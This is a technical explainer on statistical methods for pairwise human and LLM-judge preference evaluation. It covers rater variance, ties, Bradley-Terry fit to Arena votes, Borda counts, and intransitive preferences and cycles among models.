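The first row requires no extra votes. It follows from the 50% win rate, because two unrelated votes disagree with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5. The total variance of a vote is 1 − μ², which is 1 here, so the average products can be read directly as shares of the variance:

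1. Votes by different raters on the same prompt have only the prompt and its two answers in common. Prompts therefore account for 0.24, or 24% of the variance.
2. Repeated votes by one rater have both the prompt and the rater in common, which together account for 0.60. Subtracting the 0.24 for prompts leaves 0.36, or 36%, for differences between raters judging the same answers.
3. The remaining 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, or 40%, varies even when the prompt, answers and rater stay the same. This is noise and forced indifference.

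The 24% for prompts would result if A won 74.5% of the votes on half the prompts and 25.5% on the other half. A buyer with a different mix of prompts could therefore find a clear winner.

To split the remaining 40% between indifference and noise, the tester can give some raters a tie button. Without the button, they would have to vote at random whenever they saw a tie. So if they declare a tie 25% of the time, indifference accounts for 25 of the 40 percentage points and noise for the other 15.

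These estimates have their own sampling error. If every prompt has different raters, 500 prompts would give a 95% interval of about 26% to 46% for the raters' share. That is enough to show that raters differ, but not to measure precisely how much.

The raters' share also combines two kinds of difference. Some people may prefer A on most prompts, while others may react differently to particular answers. To separate these, the tester can have each person judge several prompts. Suppose one person's votes on two different prompts disagree 44% of the time. The average product of the two votes is then 0.12, so 12 of the 36 percentage points come from a general leaning towards one model, and the other 24 come from reactions to particular answers. Letting people choose their own model would help with the general leaning but do little about the reactions to particular answers.

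### When the calculation goes wrong

The calculation assumes that a rater's second vote is independent of the first, apart from their underlying preference. But people may remember their first vote and repeat it. Suppose raters would change 30% of their votes if they had no memory of the first, but in a third of those cases they remember it and repeat it. Only 20% of votes would then change, and the design above would attribute 36% of the variance to differences between raters when the correct share is 16%.

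People are less likely to recognise repeated comparisons that are mixed in with others or shown after a longer wait. But a longer wait also gives people more time to change their minds for good, which the calculation counts as noise. LLM judges can't remember their earlier votes if each run starts without a record of the last one.

The tester should also randomize the order of the answers each time. If the order stayed fixed, someone who always chose the answer on the left would appear to have a firm preference.

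Tie buttons are less reliable than the theorem assumes, because people use them differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, which the paper interprets as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. It's also possible that the annotators who declared few ties were guessing correctly on close pairs. Either way, α measures the indifference people express on a particular ballot. In the tests with placebo pairs, many people stated a preference between identical products, so the tie rate can understate indifference.

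A single tie button also groups raters who find the answers equally good with raters who can't weigh one answer's advantage against the other's. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't decide" would distinguish the two groups, if raters used the buttons as intended.

When a tester asks a rater to vote again on a prompt, the rater should see the saved original answers. A language model can write a good answer to a prompt one day and a poor one the next, so if the tester generates new answers, a changed vote may reflect those answers rather than noise in the rater's judgment.

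Even with saved answers, the 24% attributed to prompts partly reflects which answers the models happened to write. The tester can measure the effect of the particular answers by giving two raters separately generated answers to the same prompt. If disagreement rises from 38% to 42%, the average product of their votes falls from 0.24 to 0.16. Prompts then account for 16% of the variance, and the particular answers for the other 8%.

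Persistent disagreement can come from what raters check as well as from their tastes. If half the raters check citations and the other half never do, the second group will miss the same invented citation every time. Repeated votes show that the disagreement lasts, but they don't show whether it comes from taste or from checking.

### Linking votes to people

Anonymous votes also can't show which answer people value more on average, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove for populations with at least two types of people. One of their examples has three equally large groups who value summaries of different lengths as follows:

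| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose people choose between the long and medium summaries according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values as the strengths. The long summary wins 95% of the votes in the first group and 27% in each of the others, or 49.7% overall. The medium summary therefore wins slightly more votes, even though the long one has a higher average value (1.33 compared with 1). The vote count doesn't reflect this difference because the long summary can't win more than 100% of the first group's votes, however strongly that group prefers it.

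Shirali and colleagues also prove that anonymous votes aren't enough for the usual statistical methods to recover how much these values vary between people. Like Saravanan and colleagues, they propose collecting two votes and recording that the same person cast both. They take the chance that someone chooses an answer both times and subtract the square of its overall win rate. For repeated votes on the same two answers, the result is τ/4. Dividing it by the squared slope of the Bradley-Terry curve converts variation in votes into variation in value.

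At an even result the slope is 1/4, so the estimated variance is 4τ. Suppose half the raters choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose A 20% of the time. Then τ is 0.36 and the estimated variance is 1.44. Its square root, 1.2, is the estimated typical gap in value. The actual gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for the first half and −1.39 for the second. The estimate is somewhat low because the method treats the curve as a straight line, which works best for small gaps.

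Two votes per person show how much people differ, but not which answer has the higher average value. Determining that takes more votes from each person, for the same reason as in Aiyer and Shao's work on average utility.

### Choosing the best of three

Asking people to choose among three answers can reveal opposing tastes even if each person votes only once. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) study a model in which answers have measurable features, such as length, and each person gives each feature their own weight. If half the population likes length exactly as much as the other half dislikes it, every pair of answers splits 50–50, so collecting one vote per person on a wider range of pairs doesn't reveal the disagreement.

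With three answers, the split becomes visible. Suppose the answers have lengths of −1, 0 and +1 on some scale, and people's weights on length are either +2 or −2. The chance of choosing an answer is proportional to the exponential of its weight times its length, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. Someone who likes length chooses the short, medium and long answers 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7% of the time. Someone who dislikes it has the same figures in reverse. The two populations below would be indistinguishable in pairwise votes:

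| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length doesn't matter to anyone | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half like length, half dislike it | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The medium answer wins half of its head-to-head votes against each of the others, but in the divided population it is rarely anyone's favourite of the three.

Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from economics to show that, with enough people, one choice of this kind per person can identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the answers vary enough in every relevant feature and that people's tastes are unrelated to which answers they see. It also assumes that the choice formula is correct and that extreme weights are not too common.

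Many varied pairwise votes from each person would also separate the explanations, but the number needed grows with the number of features. A realistic description of a chatbot's answers could have thousands of features, so collecting enough votes would be impractical.

In a simulation, Chidambaram and colleagues created three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated person choose once, from either two or three phrases. They then trained language models to match the groups they found in the choices. With three options instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposite personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. For the third personality, it fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. All these figures were well below the 71% to 77% reached with much more data and the true personality labels. Some of the gain may come from each choice carrying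 more information, since picking one phrase out of three rejects two.

A three-way choice doesn't replace the tie button. If raters pick at random, each answer gets a third of the choices, whether the raters are indifferent or their preferences are pure noise. A third answer also gives people more to read, which could make careless votes more common when answers are long. Repeating some comparisons is probably easier for most testers and doesn't require a list of features that might matter.

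## What the Bradley-Terry model infers from an even result

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even result between A and B implies that they have the same win rate against every other model on the leaderboard. The result alone does not imply this. Bradley-Terry assumes that the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their strengths, so if each wins half the time, their strengths are equal. A's chance of beating a third model, C, depends only on sA − sC, and B's depends only on sB − sC. If sA = sB, these two gaps are the same, so A and B have the same win rate against C.

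For example, Arena gave Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 the same overall rating, 1,502, on 22 November 2026, and gave Gemini 4 Carbon 1,527. According to the formula, each Claude model should win about 46% of its votes against Carbon. If one won 50% and the other 42%, equal ratings could not explain both results.

Votes between A and B can't test the formula, because some gap in strength will reproduce any win rate between 0% and 100%. A third model makes a test possible. Three models have three win rates between them but only two independent gaps in strength, so any two of the win rates should predict the third. If L(A, B) is the natural logarithm of A's odds of beating B, the formula requires

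L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 0

Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that Bradley-Terry strengths can reproduce a set of win rates exactly if and only if the log-odds of those win rates sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. When A and B are even, the log-odds between them are zero, so the model can fit their results with a third model C exactly only if A and B have the same win rate against C.

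Singh and Davidov (2026) show in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their tests can detect a misfit only from a trio of competitors whose results break this rule. If raters have compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C, the comparisons don't form a closed loop. The formula then fits perfectly whatever the raters prefer, so its fit can't be tested.

### Two groups that each obey the formula

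The rule can fail even if every rater's votes follow the formula exactly. Suppose the raters form two groups of equal size. The strengths of A, B and C are 2, 0 and 1 in the first group, and 0, 2 and −1 in the second.

| Result | First group | Second group | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| A beats C | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| B beats C | 27% | 95% | 61% |

A and B are even head to head, but A's win rate against C is 12 points higher than B's. Someone who had only the votes against C would expect A to beat B. A's log-odds against C are 1 and B's are 0.45. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference of 0.55 corresponds to a 63% win rate for A over B, or a lead of 95 Elo points.

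The discrepancy arises because the average of several win rates generally differs from the win rate at the average gap in strength. A leads C by 1 unit in both groups. B trails C by 1 in the first group and leads by 3 in the second, so its average lead is also 1. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so increasing B's lead from 1 to 3 raises its win rate against C by only 22 percentage points, while turning the lead into a deficit of 1 lowers it by 46. The same thing happens if the two groups are kinds of prompt instead of kinds of people.

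A 12-point difference is fairly easy to detect. With a 5% significance level and 90% power, a tester would need about 315 votes on A against C and another 315 on B against C.

The rule can also fail because raters notice some differences more easily than others. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those where the difference is hidden. Both can produce an even vote, and a Bradley-Terry fit represents both as a small gap in strength. If A is more accurate than B but raters miss this when comparing them directly, A may still do better against C, whose errors are easier to spot. The results against C then reveal that the formula doesn't hold, but Xing also proves that votes alone aren't enough to separate the value of the answers from the attention raters paid to them.

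### An even record and equal ratings

A leaderboard fits each model's strength to votes against all opponents, so when the win rates don't follow the formula, the fitted strengths can't match all of them. In the two-group example, with the same number of votes for each pair, A's rating is 29 points above B's. That gap predicts that A will win 54% of its votes against B, but the actual figure is 50%. The fit also predicts 69% for A against C and 65% for B against C, but the actual figures are 73% and 61%.

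The size of the gap depends on how often raters compare each pair:

| Direct votes on A and B, relative to each of the other two pairs | A's rating lead | Predicted win rate against B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 63% |
| One tenth as many | 78 | 61% |
| As many | 29 | 54% |
| Ten times as many | 4 | 51% |

These figures assume unlimited votes, so none of the variation is sampling error. The raters' preferences are also the same in every row.

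Two models can also have equal ratings without an even head-to-head record. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 80% of the time. A and B then both have an average win rate of 60% (B wins 40% against A and 80% against C). With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the fit gives A and B the same strength, even though A usually beats B. If B beat C 88% of the time, B would get the higher rating despite losing to A, as one of Xing's examples shows.

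Equal ratings reflect how the two models did against all their opponents on the leaderboard, so someone choosing between only these two should look first at the votes that compare them directly, if there are enough of those votes.

### What the fit averages

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how a Bradley-Terry fit combines differences in what they call hidden context. This is anything that affects a vote but is missing from the data used for the fit, such as who the rater is or what standard they apply.

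If votes are unlimited and each pair is equally likely to be selected, the Bradley-Terry fit provably ranks models by Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer a model to each of the others. This is because, at the best fit, each model's average predicted win rate equals its actual average. A model with a higher fitted strength always has a higher predicted average against the same opponents, so a model with a higher actual average must get a higher strength.

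In the two-group example, A wins 62% of its votes on average and B wins 56%, so A ranks higher, even though their average strength across the groups is the same. B's lead of 3 over C in the second group adds little to its Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the developer trains the chatbot on their votes, it will mention the grant less. This slightly benefits the majority but may do much greater harm to students who need the grant.

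Borda count also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose we add a fourth model, D, with a strength of −1 in the first group and 1 in the second. B beats D 73% of the time and A beats D 61% of the time, the reverse of their results against C. A and B now have the same average win rate and the same rating. Adding D has removed A's 29-point lead, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

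*JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, avoids some of this by comparing every candidate with the same 20 "anchor" models. It reuses the stored judgments between the anchors and fits each candidate separately, so adding another candidate can't change an existing score. The choice of anchors can still change which model scores higher. A would score higher than B if C were the only anchor, but lower if D were.

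### Uneven matchups

The Borda result no longer holds when some pairs meet more often than others. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) give an extreme example with five players in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*. The second player would beat the third 60% of the time and do at least as well as the third against everyone else, but the two never play each other. In the games that are played, the second player beats the fourth 70% of the time, the third beats the fifth 99% of the time, and the fourth and fifth are almost even. The only other matchup is the first player against the second.

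Fitted to these four matchups, the model puts the third player about 640 Elo points ahead of the second and predicts that it would beat the second 98% of the time, when the correct figure is 40%. When Tang, Wang and Jin simulated 10,000 games, the confidence intervals for the two players were narrow and far apart, so they did not reveal the error. A test of fit wouldn't reveal it either, because the four matchups form a chain with no closed loop, so the fitted strengths reproduce all four win rates exactly.

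Arena's matchups are much denser than this, but they are uneven. Chiang and colleagues described a system that concentrated votes on pairs of similar models, where the result was least certain. They weighted each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection, so that the fit would estimate the result for an equal mix of pairs. If the system chose one pair four times as often as another, each vote on the more frequent pair counted a quarter as much.

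They also used "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. These measure the uncertainty in estimating the ratings that the fit would reach with unlimited votes. They don't show that those ratings correctly predict any particular matchup.

### How well the formula fits Arena's votes

Arena votes do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the typical error seems to be small. Tang, Wang and Jin used 1.49 million votes on 129 models. They learned extra features of each matchup from half the votes and tested whether these improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the other half. If the formula were correct, chance would produce an improvement as large as the one they found about once in 1,000 tests. They detected no misfit with a simpler choice of features, which suggests that the error is modest.

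They also predicted each vote from the earlier ones and measured the log loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.6931. Elo, which updates ratings after each vote, scored 0.6607. Predicting from each pair's win rate so far scored 0.6619, and a system that rates each model with several numbers instead of one scored 0.6611. The more flexible methods predicted slightly worse, even though the average model had about 23,000 votes.

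Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for the kinds of matchup where the formula fails. From about 1.8 million Arena votes, they took pairs of models with at least three common opponents and compared each pair's direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by their results against those opponents. A slope of 1 between the two means that direct votes are, on average, as one-sided as the formula predicts.

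| Relationship between the models | Slope |
|---|---|
| Different labs | 0.99 |
| Same lab, different generations | 1.10 |
| Same generation, different sizes | 1.23 |
| Two versions of one model | 1.28 |

The formula works well on average for unrelated models, but its predictions for related models are too close to 50%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while the formula predicted 60.3% from their results against other models.

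Bakshi and colleagues suggest that relatives have so much in common that votes depend on the few details where the models differ. Differences between raters could produce the same pattern. In the two-group example, A and C behave like relatives because both groups see the same gap between them, and A wins 73%. B leads C by the same amount on average, but the groups disagree about the gap, and B wins only 61%. Arena's data can't separate these explanations. The pattern does count against one prediction of Xing's attention theory, that near-copies should produce less decisive votes because they are especially hard to tell apart.

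This kind of misfit has little effect on results at or near 50%. Bakshi and colleagues model it as a multiplier on the log-odds, about 1.37 for two versions of the same model. A predicted win rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the multiplier doesn't change it, and a predicted win rate of 52% would become about 53%.

Predictions for individual pairs can be much further off. The ratings implied that yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. The multiplier raises the prediction only to 57%, which is still below the 95% interval for the observed win rate, about 59% to 71%.

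Even when the slope for unrelated models is near 1, individual pairs can deviate from the formula, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the 2024 data, with about 430 decisive votes per pair, results varied 1.71 times as much as chance alone would predict. In a smaller 2025 dataset, with about 90 per pair, the figure was 1.13. Both figures imply a typical error of about 2 percentage points per pair, if the errors are of similar size across pairs. Two models with equal ratings would then usually have an underlying direct win rate between about 46% and 54%. Some of the extra variation may come from changes over time or from several votes by the same person, which would make the formula's own error smaller.

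The overall ranking barely changes when the fit accounts for related models. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and the correction changed ratings by 2 Elo points on average and by no more than 8 for any model.

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) took trios in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third, then checked whether the final ranking kept that order. On 244,978 Arena comparisons between 57 models, Bradley-Terry kept the order in 77% of trios, more than any of the other three methods they tried. Chance could account for many of the failures, because each pair had only about 150 comparisons on average, and the researchers' test found no significant inconsistency in the data.

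Bradley-Terry predicted winners less well than Elo, with an F1 score of 0.82 compared with 0.90. F1 is a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when every prediction is right. Daynauth and colleagues attribute the gap to uneven matchups, and on a balanced dataset both methods scored 0.87.

### Why leaderboards still use it

The main advantage of the Bradley-Terry model is that it needs only one number per AI model, however many pairs the models form. It also takes opponents' strength into account, which a raw win rate does not, so a model can't get a high rating just by facing weak ones.

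Tang, Wang and Jin used simulations to show when this simplicity helps. They generated games from several patterns of win rates that had a consistent order of strength but did not fit the formula. With 1,000 players and 100,000 games, Elo predicted better than the flexible methods, which had too many numbers to learn. With 100 players and as many games, the flexible methods could do better. Results on real games were similar. Elo predicted better than pairwise win rates for tennis, Scrabble and StarCraft, where most players had met few of the others. Pairwise rates did better for Hearthstone, a card game, where the data covered 27 types of deck with an average of more than 4,600 games each.

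To compare ratings with direct votes for related AI models, Bakshi and colleagues fitted ratings to the 2025 votes between unrelated models and used them to predict the results between related ones. The typical error was 3.1 percentage points, about the same as the sampling error from 240 direct votes. A tester comparing two versions of a model would therefore usually do better to use the ratings if they have 50 direct votes, but the direct votes if they have 1,000.

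Adding votes against other opponents doesn't remove the bias. In simulated comparisons between versions or sizes of a model, 3,000 votes spread over unrelated opponents gave a typical error of 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 points for 3,000 direct votes.

Testers can also check the fit on their own data. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fits the formula to some of the comparisons, predicts the rest, and compares the log loss with that of plain pairwise win rates. If the formula predicts worse than the win rates, that is evidence of a misfit. The formula may be wrong even if it predicts better, because pairwise win rates are unreliable when each pair has few votes.

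### Methods that drop the formula

The Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve is partly a convention. Ameli and colleagues note that researchers usually prefer it to a curve based on the normal distribution because it fits real data better at the extremes and is easier to work with. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) keeps one strength per competitor but learns the curve's shape from the data.

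Yamasaki's method can start by using the logistic curve to fit the strengths. It then replaces the curve with the best-fitting one that never falls as the gap in strength grows, and repeats both steps. The new curve can be flat in places, including at 50%. Two competitors with different strengths can then be even, so an even result no longer implies that they have the same win rate against everyone else. The flat stretch at 50% also lets the method report a tie when there is too little data to rank two competitors.

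This is enough to reproduce all three win rates in the two-group example. With strengths of 0.3, 0 and −0.5 for A, B and C, the curve must give 50% at a gap of 0.3, 61% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.8. No curve works once D is added, because A's better record against C would require A to be stronger than B, while B's better record against D would require B to be stronger than A. Yamasaki found that the method improved prediction and ranking on simulated data and on football, baseball and tennis results, but did not test it on Arena votes.

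*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) presents DMLRank, a method that does not use the Bradley-Terry formula. DMLRank uses machine learning to estimate the probability of each outcome for each pair of models on each prompt, and can use an LLM judge's predictions to help. It then calculates a score directly from these probabilities. A correction based on the actual votes reduces bias from errors in the estimates and makes valid confidence intervals possible.

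Whether two models are even can depend on which score the tester calculates. Suppose the two groups in the example are kinds of prompt, so that the method can separate them. A then leads B by 62% to 56% on average win rate, but the two are level on average Bradley-Terry strength, which DMLRank can also calculate.

DMLRank also requires every pair of models to have some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt. Arena can't meet this condition for models that were never available at the same time, but a Bradley-Terry fit can still compare them indirectly through shared opponents.

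Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, object to placing all users on one scale. They design a ranking that aims for local stability, which roughly means that no sizeable group of users prefers some lower-ranked model to every model in the top k places. They found that the usual Bradley-Terry ranking can fail this test on LMArena data. The number of comparisons their method needs from each user grows roughly in proportion to k, so a stable top ten would probably take many more votes per person than Arena's early data contain.

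## When two even models fare differently against a third

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two even models must have the same win rate against every other model. Real votes can break this rule even when every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose raters have fixed rankings of three models and always vote for the one they rank higher:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
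|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | C | B |
| 25% | B | A | C |
| 25% | C | B | A |

Half the raters prefer A to B and half prefer B, so the two models are even. But A beats C 75% to 25%, while B loses to C by the same margin. No rater is careless or indifferent, yet the even result between A and B doesn't show the 50-point difference in their win rates against C.

The majority's preferences aren't transitive even though each rater's are, because A beats C and C beats B, but A doesn't beat B. A small change in the mix of raters produces a full cycle, in which most raters prefer another model to whichever one a company picks. If 48% of raters hold the ranking in the top row and 26% hold each of the others, A beats C 74% to 26%, C beats B 74% to 26%, and B beats A 52% to 48%.

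This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. In the simplest version, the three groups are the same size, and each model beats one rival and loses to the other, both by two to one.

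### Strong stochastic transitivity

Win rates call for a definition of transitivity in terms of probabilities. Suppose X beats Y at least half the time, and Y beats Z at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires X to beat Z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires more:

P(X beats Z) ≥ the larger of P(X beats Y) and P(Y beats Z)

In the example, A beats C 75% of the time and C beats B 75% of the time. A's 50% against B just satisfies the weak condition but fails the strong one, which requires at least 75%. The Bradley-Terry formula would predict 90%, because it multiplies the two odds of 3 to 1 to get 9 to 1.

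The strong condition guarantees that two even models have equal records against a third. Suppose A and B are even and both beat C. Since A wins at least half the time against B, A must beat C at least as often as B does. The same reasoning with A and B swapped shows that B must beat C at least as often as A does, so their win rates against C are equal. The argument also works if both lose to C, and the condition rules out one winning and the other losing.

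If two even models have different underlying win rates against a third, they violate strong stochastic transitivity. As Chawla and colleagues note, this rules out Bradley-Terry and every other statistical model that gives each competitor one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested an automated judge called JEV and found that the weak condition held in 98.37% of trios and the strong one in 80.21%. JEV was more reliable at judging which response was better than at judging how much better it was.

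### Where apparent cycles come from

Mixing raters can create a cycle, as in the example, and so can mixing kinds of task on which the models rank differently.

A single judge can also contradict itself if it weighs different qualities in different pairs. Suppose A's answer has no errors and a plain layout, B's has one error and a neater layout, and C's has two errors and the best layout. A judge that overlooks a difference of one error will go by layout, so it will prefer B to A and C to B. But it will notice the difference of two errors between A and C, and prefer A.

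Sampling error can produce a cycle that doesn't exist in the underlying preferences. If three models are exactly equal, the leader in each pair depends on chance. Two of the eight possible combinations of leaders are cycles, so a cycle will appear about 25% of the time. If instead A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 54%, a cycle will still appear about 14% of the time with 100 votes per pair, and about 1% of the time with 1,000.

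More votes don't rule out a cycle when one pair is exactly even. In the opening example, a large test will almost certainly find that A beats C and C beats B, but either A or B may come out slightly ahead of the other. If B does, the results form a cycle. Comparing A's and B's win rates against C is more informative, since they differ by 50 points either way.

Xing tested whether human votes on Chatbot Arena contain more cyclic structure than chance would produce, using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. Xing divided the log-odds into a part explained by one strength score per model and a cyclic remainder, which made up 4.2% of the total variation. In 2,000 datasets simulated from the Bradley-Terry formula, the cyclic remainder averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

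The excess is probably real but small. After an adjustment for sampling noise, ignoring it loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, which for pairs near 50% corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in the win rate. Xing also warns that the data combine many prompts and raters, which could explain the cyclic part even if every rater is consistent.

The log-odds can have a cyclic part without any three models beating each other in a circle. Singh and Davidov explain that such a circle occurs when the cyclic part outweighs the differences in strength, so it is most likely among models that are close in strength.

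### How often LLM judges contradict themselves

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in the verdicts of two judges from 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges compared the answers that 20 models gave to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The researchers averaged the probability that the judge assigned to each answer over both answer orders, and treated anything between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

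They then examined selected trios of models. The table compares a trio with large gaps in strength to one of closely matched models. In a contradiction involving a tie, A might beat B and B might beat C, but A only ties with C. The last column drops the tie range, so only outright cycles count.

| Judge | Models compared | Contradictions, including ties | Outright cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Large gaps | 3.98% | 0.25% |
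| GPT-4-Turbo | Closely matched | 8.45% | 2.86% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Large gaps | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Closely matched | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most often when comparing closely matched models, but most of these contradictions involved ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo often contradicted itself in both trios of models. The order of the answers affected at least one of its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, and averaging the two orders turned many of those verdicts into ties.

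Position bias also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions. In the closely matched trio, there were 217 instructions on which it kept all three preferences after the answers swapped places. Only one of these produced a contradiction, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria are also inherently inconsistent when answers are close, but one case is weak evidence for that. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria reduced the contradictions from 68 to 64 and left the number of outright cycles at 23.

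The contradictions mostly disappeared in the overall win rates, where the researchers found no outright cycle among the 1,140 possible trios of the twenty models. They found one when they replaced the balanced design with a single verdict in a random order. Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

Tests of newer judges show a similar pattern. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on 200 school texts and 200 student essays. They counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the two texts. For every judge, 0.0% of trios formed an outright cycle. The most common contradiction was that A tied with B and B tied with C, but A did not tie with C, which happened at rates from 3.6% to 29.3%.

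When two even models fare differently against a third, the results aren't necessarily mistaken. A judge may miss each of two small differences but notice their sum. So if A is even with B, and B is even with C, A may still be clearly better than C.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports much more inconsistency. Each of its 13 judges compared every pair among six answers to a question, in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. The researchers counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change to make the ranking consistent, with ties allowed. When six different models had written the answers, the average was 1.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.2 for GPT-5-Chat. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had written all six, so that the answers were closer in quality, the averages rose to 4.1 and 6.7.

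Nearly all of these changes are needed because of answer order rather than cycles. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave contradictory verdicts on 25% of the 15 pairs of closer answers when their order was swapped. Each such pair needs at least one change, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.1 changes. For GPT-5-Chat, the same calculation accounts for 6.5 of the 6.7.

The paper's explanation is "situational preference", meaning that the judge's criteria shift from one pair to the next. As evidence, it reports that necessary changes fell by 11.0% when a judge wrote one set of criteria per question and applied it to every pair. But contradictions between the two orders also fell, by 16.1%, so the improvement may have had little to do with cycles.

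A judge whose verdicts contain no cycles can still be unreliable, because it could follow a different ranking on each run. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured the two problems separately by having three models prioritise people for housing support and emergency care. Llama's verdicts had the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

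### Several rankings within one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that one language model can behave like a population of raters with different rankings. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between two options at a time in four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair repeatedly, with different wording and in both orders.

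The researchers tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the violations of strong stochastic transitivity, and rejected that explanation in nearly every case. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

They then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. For each choice, the mixture picks one of several rankings at random and uses the strengths in that ranking to set the odds, with some purely random choices added. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. Describing Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices on the dilemmas took almost five.

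The extra rankings don't always represent different values. OLMo 3 7B also needed almost five rankings for city populations, which have a correct order, so some of the rankings may be different ways of guessing. In simulations, the method also became less accurate when there were five rankings to recover.

The study tested the models' own choices between options, not how they judge answers from competing AI models. If an LLM judge works the same way, it could produce the pattern in the opening example even as the only rater.

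### Why one baseline is not enough

Many automated tests compare every model with a single baseline. In the opening example, the choice of baseline changes the order completely:

| Baseline | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| C | 75% | 25% | 50% |

A and B are even with each other, but C ranks last when A is the baseline and first when B is. A score of 50% against one baseline therefore doesn't determine a model's rank among the others.

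Xu and colleagues found a mild example among real models. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% against Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68%. Chance could explain the 4-point difference with 805 instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own answers.

When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. When one baseline was swapped for another, an average of 61% kept their rank. These figures make the rankings look less stable than they are, because two models with almost equal scores can easily swap places.

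Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues repeated this kind of test in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), using 22 newer models, five open-weight judges and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. They compared each baseline's ranking with a round-robin ranking, which uses every pair of models. When DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, the ranking from the best baseline, Gemma 3 27B, differed from the round-robin ranking on about 5 of the 231 pairs, and the ranking from the worst, o3, differed on about 21.

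Much of this difference is unrelated to cycles. The strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts couldn't help rank the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a baseline of middling strength, but comparing all the models directly when there are only two or three.

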